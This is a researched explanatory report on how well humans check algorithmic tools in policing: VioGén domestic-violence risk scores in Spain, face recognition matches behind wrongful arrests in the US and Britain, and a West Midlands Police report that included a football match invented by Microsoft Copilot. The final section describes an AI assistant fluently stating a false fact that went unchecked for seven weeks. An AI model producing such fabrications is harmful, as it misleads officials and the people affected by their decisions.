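Here *x* is 1 if an indicator is present and 0 if it is not, and *w* is its weight. The developers based an earlier version, VPR4.0, on the cases of 3,907 women who reported violence in autumn 2015, which they followed until the end of April 2016 to see which men attacked again. They doubled the weights of most indicators linked to homicide. The total placed each woman at one of five risk levels.

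| Level | Score in VPR4.0 | Typical police protection |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Up to 9.353 | Mainly follow-up calls |
| Low | Up to 21.886 | Mainly follow-up calls |
| Medium | Up to 34.715 | Patrols and checks on the man's movements |
| High | Up to 45.284 | More of the same |
| Extreme | Above 45.284 | Round-the-clock surveillance |

The developers chose these cut-offs partly to match the number of women the police could protect, so a "low" score partly reflects how many patrols were available at the time. The cut-offs stay fixed while the system is running, and a budget cut would not change anyone's score until someone revised them. Eticas therefore goes too far when it infers that the system gives only as many extreme scores as the police can afford, so that budget cuts directly reduce a woman's chance of protection.

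### Officers may only raise the score

An officer who knows of a danger that the form does not cover can raise a woman's risk level, but no officer can lower it. The Ministerio del Interior nevertheless describes the final decision as the officer's, whether or not the officer agrees with the software.

The rule protects women from officers who take violence lightly, including those whose prejudices would otherwise lead them to selective adherence. It also means that the override rate counts only disagreements in which an officer considered the score too low. An officer who considered half the scores too high and the rest correct would have an override rate of zero.

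Officers also influence the score before they see it, because they decide how to answer each question. If an officer treats a vague remark as a death threat, the score may rise without an override. Some of the agreement between officers and VioGén may therefore reflect the officers' own judgement. But the officer who checks the score also supplied the information behind it, so an earlier attack that the officer never learned about will be missing from both the score and the check.

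### Where the 95% figure comes from

Eticas attributes the figure to a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also attributes it to a 2014 study. The figure is therefore older than the data behind VPR4.0, and the police have since replaced that version twice.

Later reports often present the 95% figure as current. The audit states that officers keep the score in 95% of cases, but elsewhere that 95% of officers keep it. These claims differ, because if every officer raised one score in twenty, 95% of scores would be kept but no officer would have kept them all. Eticas' web page about the audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the figure without a source or date. A 2024 New York Times investigation attributed it to officials, and the newspaper's *Spain overhauls domestic violence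 system after criticism* (2025) then presented it as the newspaper's own finding. The officials may have had a newer count that happened to match the old one, but the newspaper did not say what period their figure covered.

The true rate could have changed a lot since 2014. *La lucha contra la violencia de género* (2013), an article in the interior ministry's journal, counted 15,756 cases at low risk or above in March 2013. By 2021 there were about 38,000, according to the audit's figures. Eticas also cites a report that officers relied more on the software when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. But training or publicity about killings may have made some officers more willing to raise a score.

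### The same override rate at three police stations

Even a current figure of 95% would not show whether officers were catching errors. In a hypothetical example, three police stations each assess 1,000 women and raise 50 of the scores, an override rate of 5%. A score counts as too low if the facts available to the officer justified a higher level.

| | Station A | Station B | Station C |
|---|---|---|---|
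| Scores that are too low | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Scores that officers raise | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Raised scores that were too low | 36 | 2 | 50 |
| Low scores that officers miss | 4 | 38 | 350 |

Officers at station A provide real oversight because they correct 90% of the errors, though they also make 14 unnecessary increases. Station B's officers do no better than they would by picking 50 files at random. At station C, every override is right, but the software makes so many errors that officers still miss seven out of eight.

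A ministry could not distinguish these stations by their override rates alone. Ordering officers to raise more scores would help at station C, but at station B it would mostly move patrols to women who need them less.

### What a study of American judges adds

Researchers can measure the quality of overrides, but counting later outcomes is not enough. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who decided on bail with an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved after release, so the researchers developed quasi-experimental methods to estimate accuracy. These methods use differences that arise in real decisions in place of a controlled trial.

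They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides that were no better than random. These judges resemble the officers at station B. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. This smaller group seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to a striking event, though the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

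The results support the objection that people often misjudge when to depart from software, but they also show that some people judge this well, which an average would hide. A police force could identify those people, find out what they ask victims that others do not, and teach it to everyone else.

When an officer in Spain raises a woman's risk score, she gets more protection. If her partner does not attack her again, researchers cannot tell whether the protection worked or she was never in much danger. A fairer test would compare women whose cases happened to go to officers who often raise scores with similar women whose cases went to officers who rarely do. If the first group suffered less repeat violence, raising scores more often probably helped.

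Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, told The New York Times that officers should record their own decision before they see the score. If they did, the ministry could see where officers and the software disagreed, including cases where the officer thought the score was too high, and follow what happened to the women in those cases.

### Repeat violence and killings after a low score

The interior ministry told The New York Times that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk had reported further harm. The rate rose with the risk level, as it should, but the newspaper gave no rates for the higher levels. The true rates are probably higher, because some women do not report a second attack.

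A common measure of such tools is the area under the curve, or AUC. An AUC of 0.7 means that a woman who is attacked again has a 70% chance of having received a higher score than a woman who is not. Guessing gives 0.5. AlgorithmWatch reports that VioGén's developers found values between 0.658 and 0.8. *Man and machine* gives a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools that American courts use before trial, so VioGén seems to rank people about as well as similar systems, at least by its developers' account.

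Since 2007, men have killed at least 247 women whom the police had previously assessed with VioGén. The ministry would not disclose their scores, so The New York Times examined reports from a judicial agency that gave the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed. Of these, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk.

To judge VioGén from these deaths, we also need to know how many women were at each risk level. According to Eticas, 87% to 94% of active cases between 2015 and 2021 were at the two lowest levels. If the scores had been worthless and 90% of women were at those levels, about 88 of the 98 women killed would have come from them. The actual number was 55. On these figures, women at medium risk or above were about seven times as likely to be killed as women at the lower levels.

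This estimate is rough because the judicial reports span 2010 to 2022, while the figures for active cases give women's current levels, which may differ from their first scores. Women at higher levels also received more protection, which may have prevented some killings and made the score look less accurate than it was. An older figure, from a leaked judicial document, is less favourable to VioGén. According to AlgorithmWatch, the document showed that 14 of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their abuser had a low or unspecified risk level. About 94% of active cases were at the lowest two levels in 2015, so a score with no predictive value would have produced about the same result, though 15 cases are too few to prove much.

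Because so many women are at the lower risk levels, most of those who die may have had little protection even if the score ranks women fairly well. The ranking is useful to a commander who has enough staff for only a tenth of cases, but a low score is weak evidence that an individual woman is safe.

### Lobna Hemid

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack at their home near Madrid. She told the police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer completed the form, VioGén put her at low risk, and the police accepted the result. Her husband spent the night in custody and was released the next day. Seven weeks later, he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

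The New York Times found information that could have changed the assessment. Hemid's neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but both said the police had not interviewed them. The police wrote in a report that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. They have not released the completed form, so it is unclear whether the software gave too little weight to what the officer entered or the officer never entered the important facts.

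The score also seems to have discouraged people from helping later. Hemid won a restraining order within days, but her family and friends said her husband largely ignored it and moved to a flat less than 500 metres away. Her brother-in-law said he asked her lawyer for help and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". His account suggests that people treated the first score as settled, even though breaching a restraining order is new evidence of risk. The current rules require a full new assessment after such a breach.

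Other women have struggled to give the police the facts. One woman from a southern village, whom the newspaper calls Luz, repeatedly received a low score because she was afraid and ashamed to tell everything to officers, some of whom she knew. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her risk level rose to extreme. A woman whom Eticas interviewed said that officers in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. She therefore received no score there that an officer could have overridden. Police in another city took the complaint, and VioGén put her at high risk.

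### When judges rely on the police score

A judge who decides on a restraining order could provide a second check. The police send the judge and the prosecutor a report with the risk level and the officer's answers to each question. But if the judge relies on the risk level, the officer's and the judge's decisions both depend on the same form.

In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused a restraining order the next day, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record, even though she came to court with a swollen black eye. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020, her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her.

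AlgorithmWatch describes another case, in Castellón in 2018, in which a judge refused to ban a man from seeing his two daughters. His wife, identified as Itziar P., had recorded his threats and asked for the ban. The judge refused partly because of a low risk score, and the man killed both girls seven months later. The judge was deciding whether the children would be safe, but the form estimated the danger to their mother. In 2019, the ministry added a separate warning for children at risk.

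A police manual, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), describes the assessment as an aid to professional decisions that does not prove the reported facts. For the most dangerous cases, the report now recommends that the court order a further evaluation by an expert, who can find out things that the officer did not.

A high score can also help judges protect a victim. Ángeles Carmona, who heads a judicial observatory on domestic violence, told AlgorithmWatch about a man in Seville who had to wear a tracking wristband after VioGén rated him likely to attack again. When the police saw him moving quickly towards the victim's home, they broke in and stopped him from suffocating her.

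### The ministry's defence

The interior ministry says that killings are too rare to predict accurately, and that some of those in the judicial reports happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. It also points out that only about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment. That percentage is weak evidence of how well VioGén works, because it would be tiny even if the police assigned scores at random.

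The argument about the rarity of homicide is stronger. VioGén has had a separate scale for homicide since 2019. According to the developers' figures, reported by Eticas, the scale identifies 84% of homicide cases and correctly clears 60% of the others, and 19% of the cases it flags are homicides. These figures imply that about one case in ten in the sample ended in homicide. If only 0.03% did, as in the ministry's figures, the scale would flag 40% of all cases, and fewer than one in 1,500 of those would end in homicide. The police cannot guard so many women around the clock.

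The ministry's main evidence of success is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to about 15% of cases since 2007. Better protection probably contributed, but VioGén was only one part of Spain's response, which also included specialised courts, new police units and electronic tags. Researchers cannot easily separate the effects of these measures, since it would be unethical to leave some women unassessed for comparison. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has studied VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch in 2020 that it was among the best tools available, and told The New York Times in 2024 that its effectiveness remained unclear.

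### An audit without access to the data

Eticas offered to do an internal audit of VioGén for free, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas therefore worked with a foundation for survivors of domestic violence to interview 31 women, and surveyed seven lawyers. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire, and 35% had never learned their score. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Eticas acknowledges that the sample is not representative, but the accounts are useful evidence of how information can be lost before the software calculates a score.

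The audit's statistical analysis is weaker. Eticas examined 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 after they had reported violence. It counted 71 of them as VioGén's "false negatives" because they had no protection order. But judges grant these orders, and they can disagree with the score. Hemid had a restraining order despite her low score, so this method would not have counted her as a false negative.

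Eticas's data also do not establish its finding that VioGén gave lower scores to women without children. Of the 21 women without children, 6 had protection orders, compared with 48 of the 100 women with children. This difference may reflect something about the courts, but it does not show how VioGén scored either group. Eticas would have needed the women's actual scores, which is a good argument for its main demand, independent access to the data.

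### The overhaul of January 2025

The ministry signed new rules on 15 January 2025, and they took effect on 30 June. The new version, VioGén 2, has no "negligible" risk level. The ministry explained that the label had seemed to suggest women were safe, when some later suffered serious attacks. Women who would have been rated "negligible" are now rated "low". The new label is less misleading, but the change does not by itself improve the prediction or add patrols.

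Other changes could improve the human check. Officers must try to leave fewer questions marked "not known". They must also tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, which gives her a chance to correct a mistake. After a killing, a specialist police unit must add a full report to the system. Officers still cannot lower a score, and the software does not learn from new cases by itself.

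Women at low risk may get less attention than before. Eticas reported that the police reassessed them every 60 days under the old rules. The police now have up to 90 days if no court order is in force.

The Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) confirms that the four-level scale was in use by October 2025, but does not show that women are safer. Comparisons with earlier years will also need care, because the new "low" level combines the old "negligible" and "low" levels. If repeat harm stayed at 8% for women formerly at negligible risk and 14% for those formerly at low risk, and the groups kept their 2021 sizes, the new level would have a rate of about 11%. The rate for "low" would appear to have fallen by three points even though neither group's rate had changed.

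## Face recognition and wrongful arrests in the United States and Britain

A detective who searches a photo database may have only a picture of a suspect until the software supplies a possible name, whereas a Spanish officer interviews a woman before VioGén scores her risk. Police are meant to treat the name as a lead, and they usually have far longer to check it than a dispatcher or a Patriot crew has to react. Even so, police in Florida and New York arrested men who said they had been somewhere else, and British inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a search result is not evidence.

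### How a search finds lookalikes

In retrospective face recognition, police search stored photos after a crime using a picture of the suspect, often from a security camera or a phone. The software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the numbers for every stored photo, and lists the most similar photos. British police use the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. A trained operator compares the listed photos with the original picture. If the operator sees a match, it goes to the investigating officer, who should weigh it alongside the other evidence.

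The list does not show whether the culprit is in the database. If the police have never photographed the culprit, the search can find only lookalikes.

A larger database makes the best lookalike more convincing, just as the tallest of a million men is usually taller than the tallest of a thousand. Most systems also use a threshold, a minimum similarity score for a photo to count as a possible match. If *f* is the chance that a random stranger's photo passes the threshold, and the database holds *N* photos of strangers, then

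chance of at least one wrong candidate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

The formula assumes that each stranger's chance is independent of the others'. The table uses an invented value of one in ten million for *f*.

| Photos of strangers | Average number of wrong candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 16.5 million | 1.65 | 81% |

With a database the size of Britain's, an error rate of one in ten million would produce a wrong candidate in four searches out of five. A stricter threshold would remove some lookalikes but also miss some culprits, because a blurred picture lowers the right person's score.

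Suppose police run 100 searches on the largest database in the table, and the culprit's photo is in the database for half of them. Even if the software ranks the culprit first in all 50 of those searches, about 40 of the other 50 will still return someone, so about 40 of the roughly 90 people ranked first will be innocent.

These errors are hard for an operator to catch by eye. The software searches millions of faces for the ones that most resemble the suspect, so even a wrong candidate usually looks similar. An officer therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the face, such as where the person was, how tall they are, or whether anything else connects them to the crime. This is the purpose of the rule that a match is a lead and not evidence.

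### Three arrests in Florida and New York

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. Facial recognition software matched an image of the suspect to a photo of a man named Dillon. When the police arrested him, he told them he had been more than 300 miles away at the time of the incident. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the match was the key evidence police used to challenge his alibi.

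This reversed the proper check. An alibi is a reason to doubt a match, because its truth does not depend on what the man looks like. Phone records, card payments or witnesses might have settled the question, whereas the match could show only that Dillon resembled the suspect, as an innocent lookalike would.

Dillon later cleared his name. In June 2026, he joined a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought against the Jacksonville Beach police and others. The complaint argues that the police let an error-prone AI system "stand in for an investigation".

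In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after using face recognition to investigate a case of public lewdness in Manhattan. Williams told CBS New York that he is 6 feet 2 inches tall, while the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. A face search takes no account of height, so the eight-inch difference was independent information that should have stopped the arrest.

Williams then spent two days in custody on a charge of indecent exposure, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. His lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, said the defense told prosecutors it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene, but they continued the case. It was eventually dismissed. Williams said he still thinks about how he might have had to register as a sex offender.

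The prosecutors should have been a second check on the police. They had more time than the arresting officers and, by Akerman's account, they knew of evidence from outside the system. Like the Spanish judges who relied on a low risk score, they did not promptly correct the first mistake.

Dismissing a case does not undo all the harm of a wrongful arrest. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a 38-year-old man she calls "Nick", whom Jacksonville Sheriff's officers wrongly arrested. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order temporarily separated him from his daughter. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report they should have erased remained.

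*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, mentions a grandmother who spent six months in jail after a wrong match.

### When a witness agrees with the software

Detectives can try to confirm a match by showing the person's photo to a witness. But the software chose the person for looking like the culprit, so even a witness with an accurate memory may well pick an innocent lookalike. The identification can then seem like separate evidence when it rests on the same resemblance as the match.

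The earlier example with 50 culprits and 40 innocent people shows how much this matters. Suppose, using invented rates, that a witness recognises the real culprit 80% of the time. The witness might wrongly pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if the police found that suspect in some other way, such as through a car seen nearby, but 60% of the time if the suspect is a close lookalike.

| How police found the innocent suspects | Culprits picked | Innocent people picked | Share of picks that are right |
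|---|---|---|---|
| Without using their faces | 40 | 4 | 91% |
| Through a face search | 40 | 24 | 63% |

Before the witness saw any photo, 56% of the suspects were guilty. When the suspects came from a face search, this rises to only 63% among those the witness identifies, but a detective who treats the identification as independent of the search may think the figure is above 90%. The Patriot crew made a similar mistake when they took the missing IFF reply as support for a classification that already relied on it.

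This kind of contamination is hard to see in a case file, which would record a search result, an operator's comparison and a witness's identification as three steps, even though all three may depend on one resemblance. The European Union's AI Act generally requires a second reviewer for such systems. That reviewer can catch a careless comparison but is looking at the same two faces, and so may be misled by the same resemblance.

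Police could avoid most of the problem by finding other evidence before approaching a witness. They could also fill the line-up with people who resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does. An innocent suspect would then stand out less, but the witness might also find it harder to recognise a guilty one.

### What British inspectors found

The British government had relied on human checks to make up for a known bias in the algorithm that police used to search the national database. A National Physical Laboratory study found the bias. In its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the government wrote that the police were confident that "established training, processes and operational practices" protected the public from it. The government still asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the matter.

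In November 2026, the inspectorate published its report on the use of retrospective facial recognition (RFR) by police forces and the National Crime Agency. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) gives the report's main findings, drawing on a *Guardian* article. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to corroborate a possible match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action.

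Investigators who do not know the rule cannot apply it, however much time they have. The inspectors' findings therefore undermine the government's confidence in training and procedure. However, the findings do not show how often these failures led to a wrongful arrest, since "some investigators" could mean a handful or several hundred.

Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. In those searches, about 216,000 in total, somebody had to decide whether a face was the right one. The 74% figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a search that returns only lookalikes also counts.

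Confirmed matches can be much rarer. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, or about 2%. They included 24 matches or verifications from a separate database of child abuse images. Computer Weekly reported that many of Scotland's custody photos were too poor to search, which may make the rate unusually low. But the gap between 74% and 2% is a reason to be careful with statistics that count possible matches as successes.

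The inspectors also found that some users uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which are harder for the software to match. Forces had kept custody photos that they should have deleted. This invades people's privacy and adds potential lookalikes to the database, so a person whose photo should no longer be there can become a suspect.

In 2025 the inspectorate had itself urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. These checks could solve crimes that police would otherwise stop investigating, but they also mean more searches with weak images and no other leads. In those searches, a wrong candidate is more likely and the detective has less evidence to test it against.

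Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately. He welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". Pete Fussey, a professor at the University of Southampton and former police adviser, said that the report gave examples of investigators who took the computer's suggestions at face value, although the law requires meaningful human scrutiny.

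### Who is most likely to be the wrong match

The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) cites research relevant to a Metropolitan Police pilot of face recognition on officers' phones. The false positive rate it gives for Black women is 9.9%, the highest of any group it mentions. If this is the rate for people who are not in the database, about one in ten searches on Black women who are not in it would wrongly match them to someone else.

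Better software makes fewer errors, but it may still make more of them for some groups than for others, and a low average error rate can hide the difference. CaraComp's article on the inspection describes research, covered by the Federation of American Scientists, on the system that performed best as of March 2025. For every false positive among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, that system produced 358 among West African women over 65. These two groups are extremes, so most differences between groups are smaller.

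The number of wrong matches a group faces depends on how often police scan its members as well as on the error rate. Bot Mutiny reports that ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people whom South Wales Police officers selected for face scans in 2025, but about 7% of the population. This does not prove prejudice, because the people officers meet on the street may differ from the population as a whole. If the error rate for minorities were five times as high as for everyone else, they would make up 61% of the wrong matches. With the same error rates, they would make up 27% if officers had scanned people in proportion to the population.

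Selective adherence could add to this. The operator who compares the photos may also be unable to correct the software's bias, because people often find it harder to tell apart faces from groups less familiar to them.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias in the national database's algorithm only in late 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

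The ICO has since audited several forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that compliance was better for live cameras than for retrospective searches. The ICO wanted improvements in senior oversight, training, record keeping and checks on accuracy and bias. The inspectorate later found largely the same weaknesses.

### New York's missing reviews

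In August 2025, the Legal Aid Society asked the inspector general for the New York City Police Department (NYPD) to investigate the department's use of face recognition, in a letter titled *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies*. The inspector general's office, part of the city's Department of Investigation, published a report on 17 November 2026. It found that the NYPD largely complied with the city's surveillance transparency law but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping.

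CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports that the police had run about 26,000 searches and that 8,700 of them, about a third, skipped the supervisor's check that the department's procedure required. Those searches lacked the protection of a second review, though their matches were not necessarily wrong.

Completing all the checks might not have prevented Williams's arrest. A supervisor who only compares two faces will probably approve a good lookalike, but would have a better chance of catching the mistake by also asking for the suspect's height and where the matched person was at the time of the crime. The department could therefore reach 100% compliance without making its oversight much more effective.

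The NYPD had already revised its policy in February 2026. Its *Facial Recognition* (2026) lists changes to information security, data retention and the removal of access from staff who no longer need it. These rules protect people's data but do little to stop a detective from acting on a false match. A spokesperson said the department was reviewing the inspector general's report.

### Live cameras and watchlists

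Live face recognition instead scans people as they pass a camera and compares their faces with a watchlist, a limited set of people the police are looking for. The software raises an alert only if a face is similar enough to one on the list. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST.

A watchlist usually contains far fewer faces than a national database, so each passer-by has fewer possible lookalikes. The police can also take a clear picture, speak to the person straight away, and let them go within minutes if their documents show that the alert is wrong. In a retrospective search, the suspect may live hundreds of miles away and learn of the match only when arrested.

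The Metropolitan Police's figures for 2024–25 suggest that live facial recognition alerts are usually right. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were correct, a positive predictive value of 99.5%, and that the operations led to 962 arrests. The false alerts affected ten people, but an officer has much better grounds for trusting a live alert than a name from a database search.

In a later pilot in Croydon, south London, the cameras scanned almost half a million people and the force reported one false alert. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the police had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not verify this.

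Police in Western Australia report similar results from a five-month trial. Their cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces, which led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) notes that a person reviewed every alert. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate. As with the knife scanner, the share of alerts that were wrong is more informative than the rate of one error per 153,000 faces. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, that share was at most 7%.

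These figures exclude wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, and other forces may do worse. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026), a kind of oversight that no officer on the street could have provided.

### Arrests credited to face recognition

Supporters can point to crimes that police might not have solved without face recognition. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office factsheet, credits retrospective searches with arrests and convictions, and notes that they can also identify missing or dead people. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which announced new legislation and an independent watchdog, says the technology helps catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year.

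Without a face search, detectives may circulate the picture to colleagues or the public, who can also mistake a stranger for someone they know. Some people whom software wrongly matched might otherwise have escaped suspicion, but others might have become suspects because of a mistaken witness. Nobody has shown how the error rates of software and human recognition compare in real investigations.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, holds that face recognition is too dangerous in police hands even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). Better checks on matches would therefore not answer its objection.

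Arrest totals are also flawed evidence of accuracy because they include arrests of innocent people. Dillon's arrest resulted from a match, so a force that counted arrests would have recorded it as a success. The total is meaningful only after someone follows each case to its end and subtracts the people who turned out to be innocent.

### Wrong matches that nobody counts

CBS News reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States in recent years. The Legal Aid Society has seen seven in New York in five years. Since one organisation in one city has found so many, the national count is probably far from complete.

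Many wrong matches would never reach a journalist or a civil rights lawyer. Police may question someone and let them go without mentioning the software. A defendant may plead guilty to get out of jail sooner, or may not be able to afford a defence like Nick's, which cost $45,000. Others may never learn that a face search led the police to them. The British inspectors found that police did not always log their searches. Without a log, even a later review could not trace the mistake.

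A police force could measure part of the problem without waiting for an innocent person to complain. It could mix pictures of volunteers who are not in the database into ordinary searches and count how often operators confirm a match. Every confirmed match would be an error. In a training exercise, the force could then give investigators some of these false matches, together with an alibi or a difference in height, and see how many investigators notice the error.

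## An invented football match in a West Midlands Police report

A sentence from an AI assistant can look like any other in a police report, unlike a face match, which reaches a detective labelled as software output. In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a safety committee in Birmingham a report that mentioned a football match between West Ham United and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The match never took place. It came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and had been in the force's plans for almost seven weeks. The chief constable later told MPs twice that AI was not the source.

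### How the force came to recommend a ban

Maccabi Tel Aviv were due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city's safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and other bodies discuss safety at events, met to consider the arrangements. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, reconstructed the planning from about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of meetings. He sent his preliminary findings to the Home Secretary on 14 January 2026.

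Police commanders at first planned to admit the visiting fans, although they knew the match was risky. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, describes reliable intelligence from early September that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves".

On 1 October, a chief inspector held a video call with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier, when serious disorder broke out. In a later review, the UK Football Policing Unit called the events in Amsterdam the "tipping point" for the ban. Nobody recorded the call. The chief inspector briefed his superiors within a day, but he did not write up his handwritten notes in an email until 9 October, after which he disposed of the notes.

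The silver commander briefed the safety group on 7 October, and Cooke found the briefing largely accurate. Two days later, the group's chair asked the police to explain more clearly why the fans should be kept out. The gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter that contained false and exaggerated statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October, after another oral briefing, the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi no tickets.

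The Prime Minister publicly called this the wrong decision. The group met again on 24 October for what its chair called a "wholly fresh consideration", and he asked the police to set out their evidence in writing. The silver commander's report for that meeting included the West Ham match, and the ban remained in place.

### What the invented match could have caused

The group gave its first advice eight days before it considered the report, so the report cannot have caused that advice. According to Cooke, the earlier oral briefings did not mention the invented match either. At most, the invented match could have influenced the group when it reconsidered the ban.

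The commanders, however, had known about the supposed match since September. Guildford (2026), then chief constable, told the committee in a letter that an intelligence manager ran the Copilot search on 5 September and emailed the result to the silver commander the same day. The silver commander noted it in his plan, and the intelligence manager mentioned it at the first gold meeting on 17 September.

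Even so, the match probably made little difference to their recommendation. They kept planning to admit the fans for weeks after the search. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, read the passage about the match aloud to MPs. It gave a date and a competition but alleged no trouble. A recent visit to London without reported disorder would, if anything, have been a reason to let the fans in.

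Other AI output may have contributed to the ban even if the invented match did not. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It also says that an AI search supplied some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October, which the chair received six days before the first decision. The committee does not identify the claims.

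### Errors that leaned one way

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and attributed only the first to AI.

| Claim in the report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and the force's own records said about 2,000 |
| More than 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | The report merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
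| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police said one flag; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one assault on one driver, and people also damaged other taxis |
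| They threw members of the public into a river | A pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

Some of these errors look like ordinary human confusion. The Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but in connection with an Israeli match in Paris. Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption". Lord Mann thought someone had calculated the number of violent fans by adding about 400 people in a casino to a separate group of 50 to 70 in the street.

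All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse. If each error had been equally likely to make things look better or worse, the chance of all seven making them look worse would have been 1 in 128. The real chance is higher because the errors were not independent and Cooke listed only some of them, but carelessness alone is still an unlikely explanation.

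Cooke concluded that the officers had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. He found no sign that antisemitism or malign intent had influenced them. The Home Affairs Committee agreed about the confirmation bias but could not rule out that political pressure had contributed to the ban.

A less charitable explanation is that the police were defending a decision they had already made. The silver commander who wrote the exaggerated report had given a mostly accurate briefing 17 days earlier, before the national criticism. When an MP asked Lord Mann whether the facts had changed to fit the decision, he answered, "Correct." Both explanations may be true, but the remedies differ. Having someone argue the other side before a decision is made can counter confirmation bias. If officers are writing to justify a decision, somebody else should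 compile the evidence.

Accurate evidence might still have led to a ban, since the threats against the fans were real, but it would have drawn more attention to ways to protect the fans. Lord Mann had suggested selling fewer tickets and bringing the fans by coach from London, and Maccabi had told him that its most militant supporters were not coming.

### Seven weeks without a check

Copilot uses a language model, which can produce false statements, known as hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. The false statement about the match was easy to believe because it named an exact date and a real competition. West Ham played Olympiacos of Greece in a European match that day. Lord Mann thought Maccabi had been playing a Ukrainian team, according to UK Parliament's transcript of his evidence. Anyone who looked up either club's results would have found the mistake within a minute.

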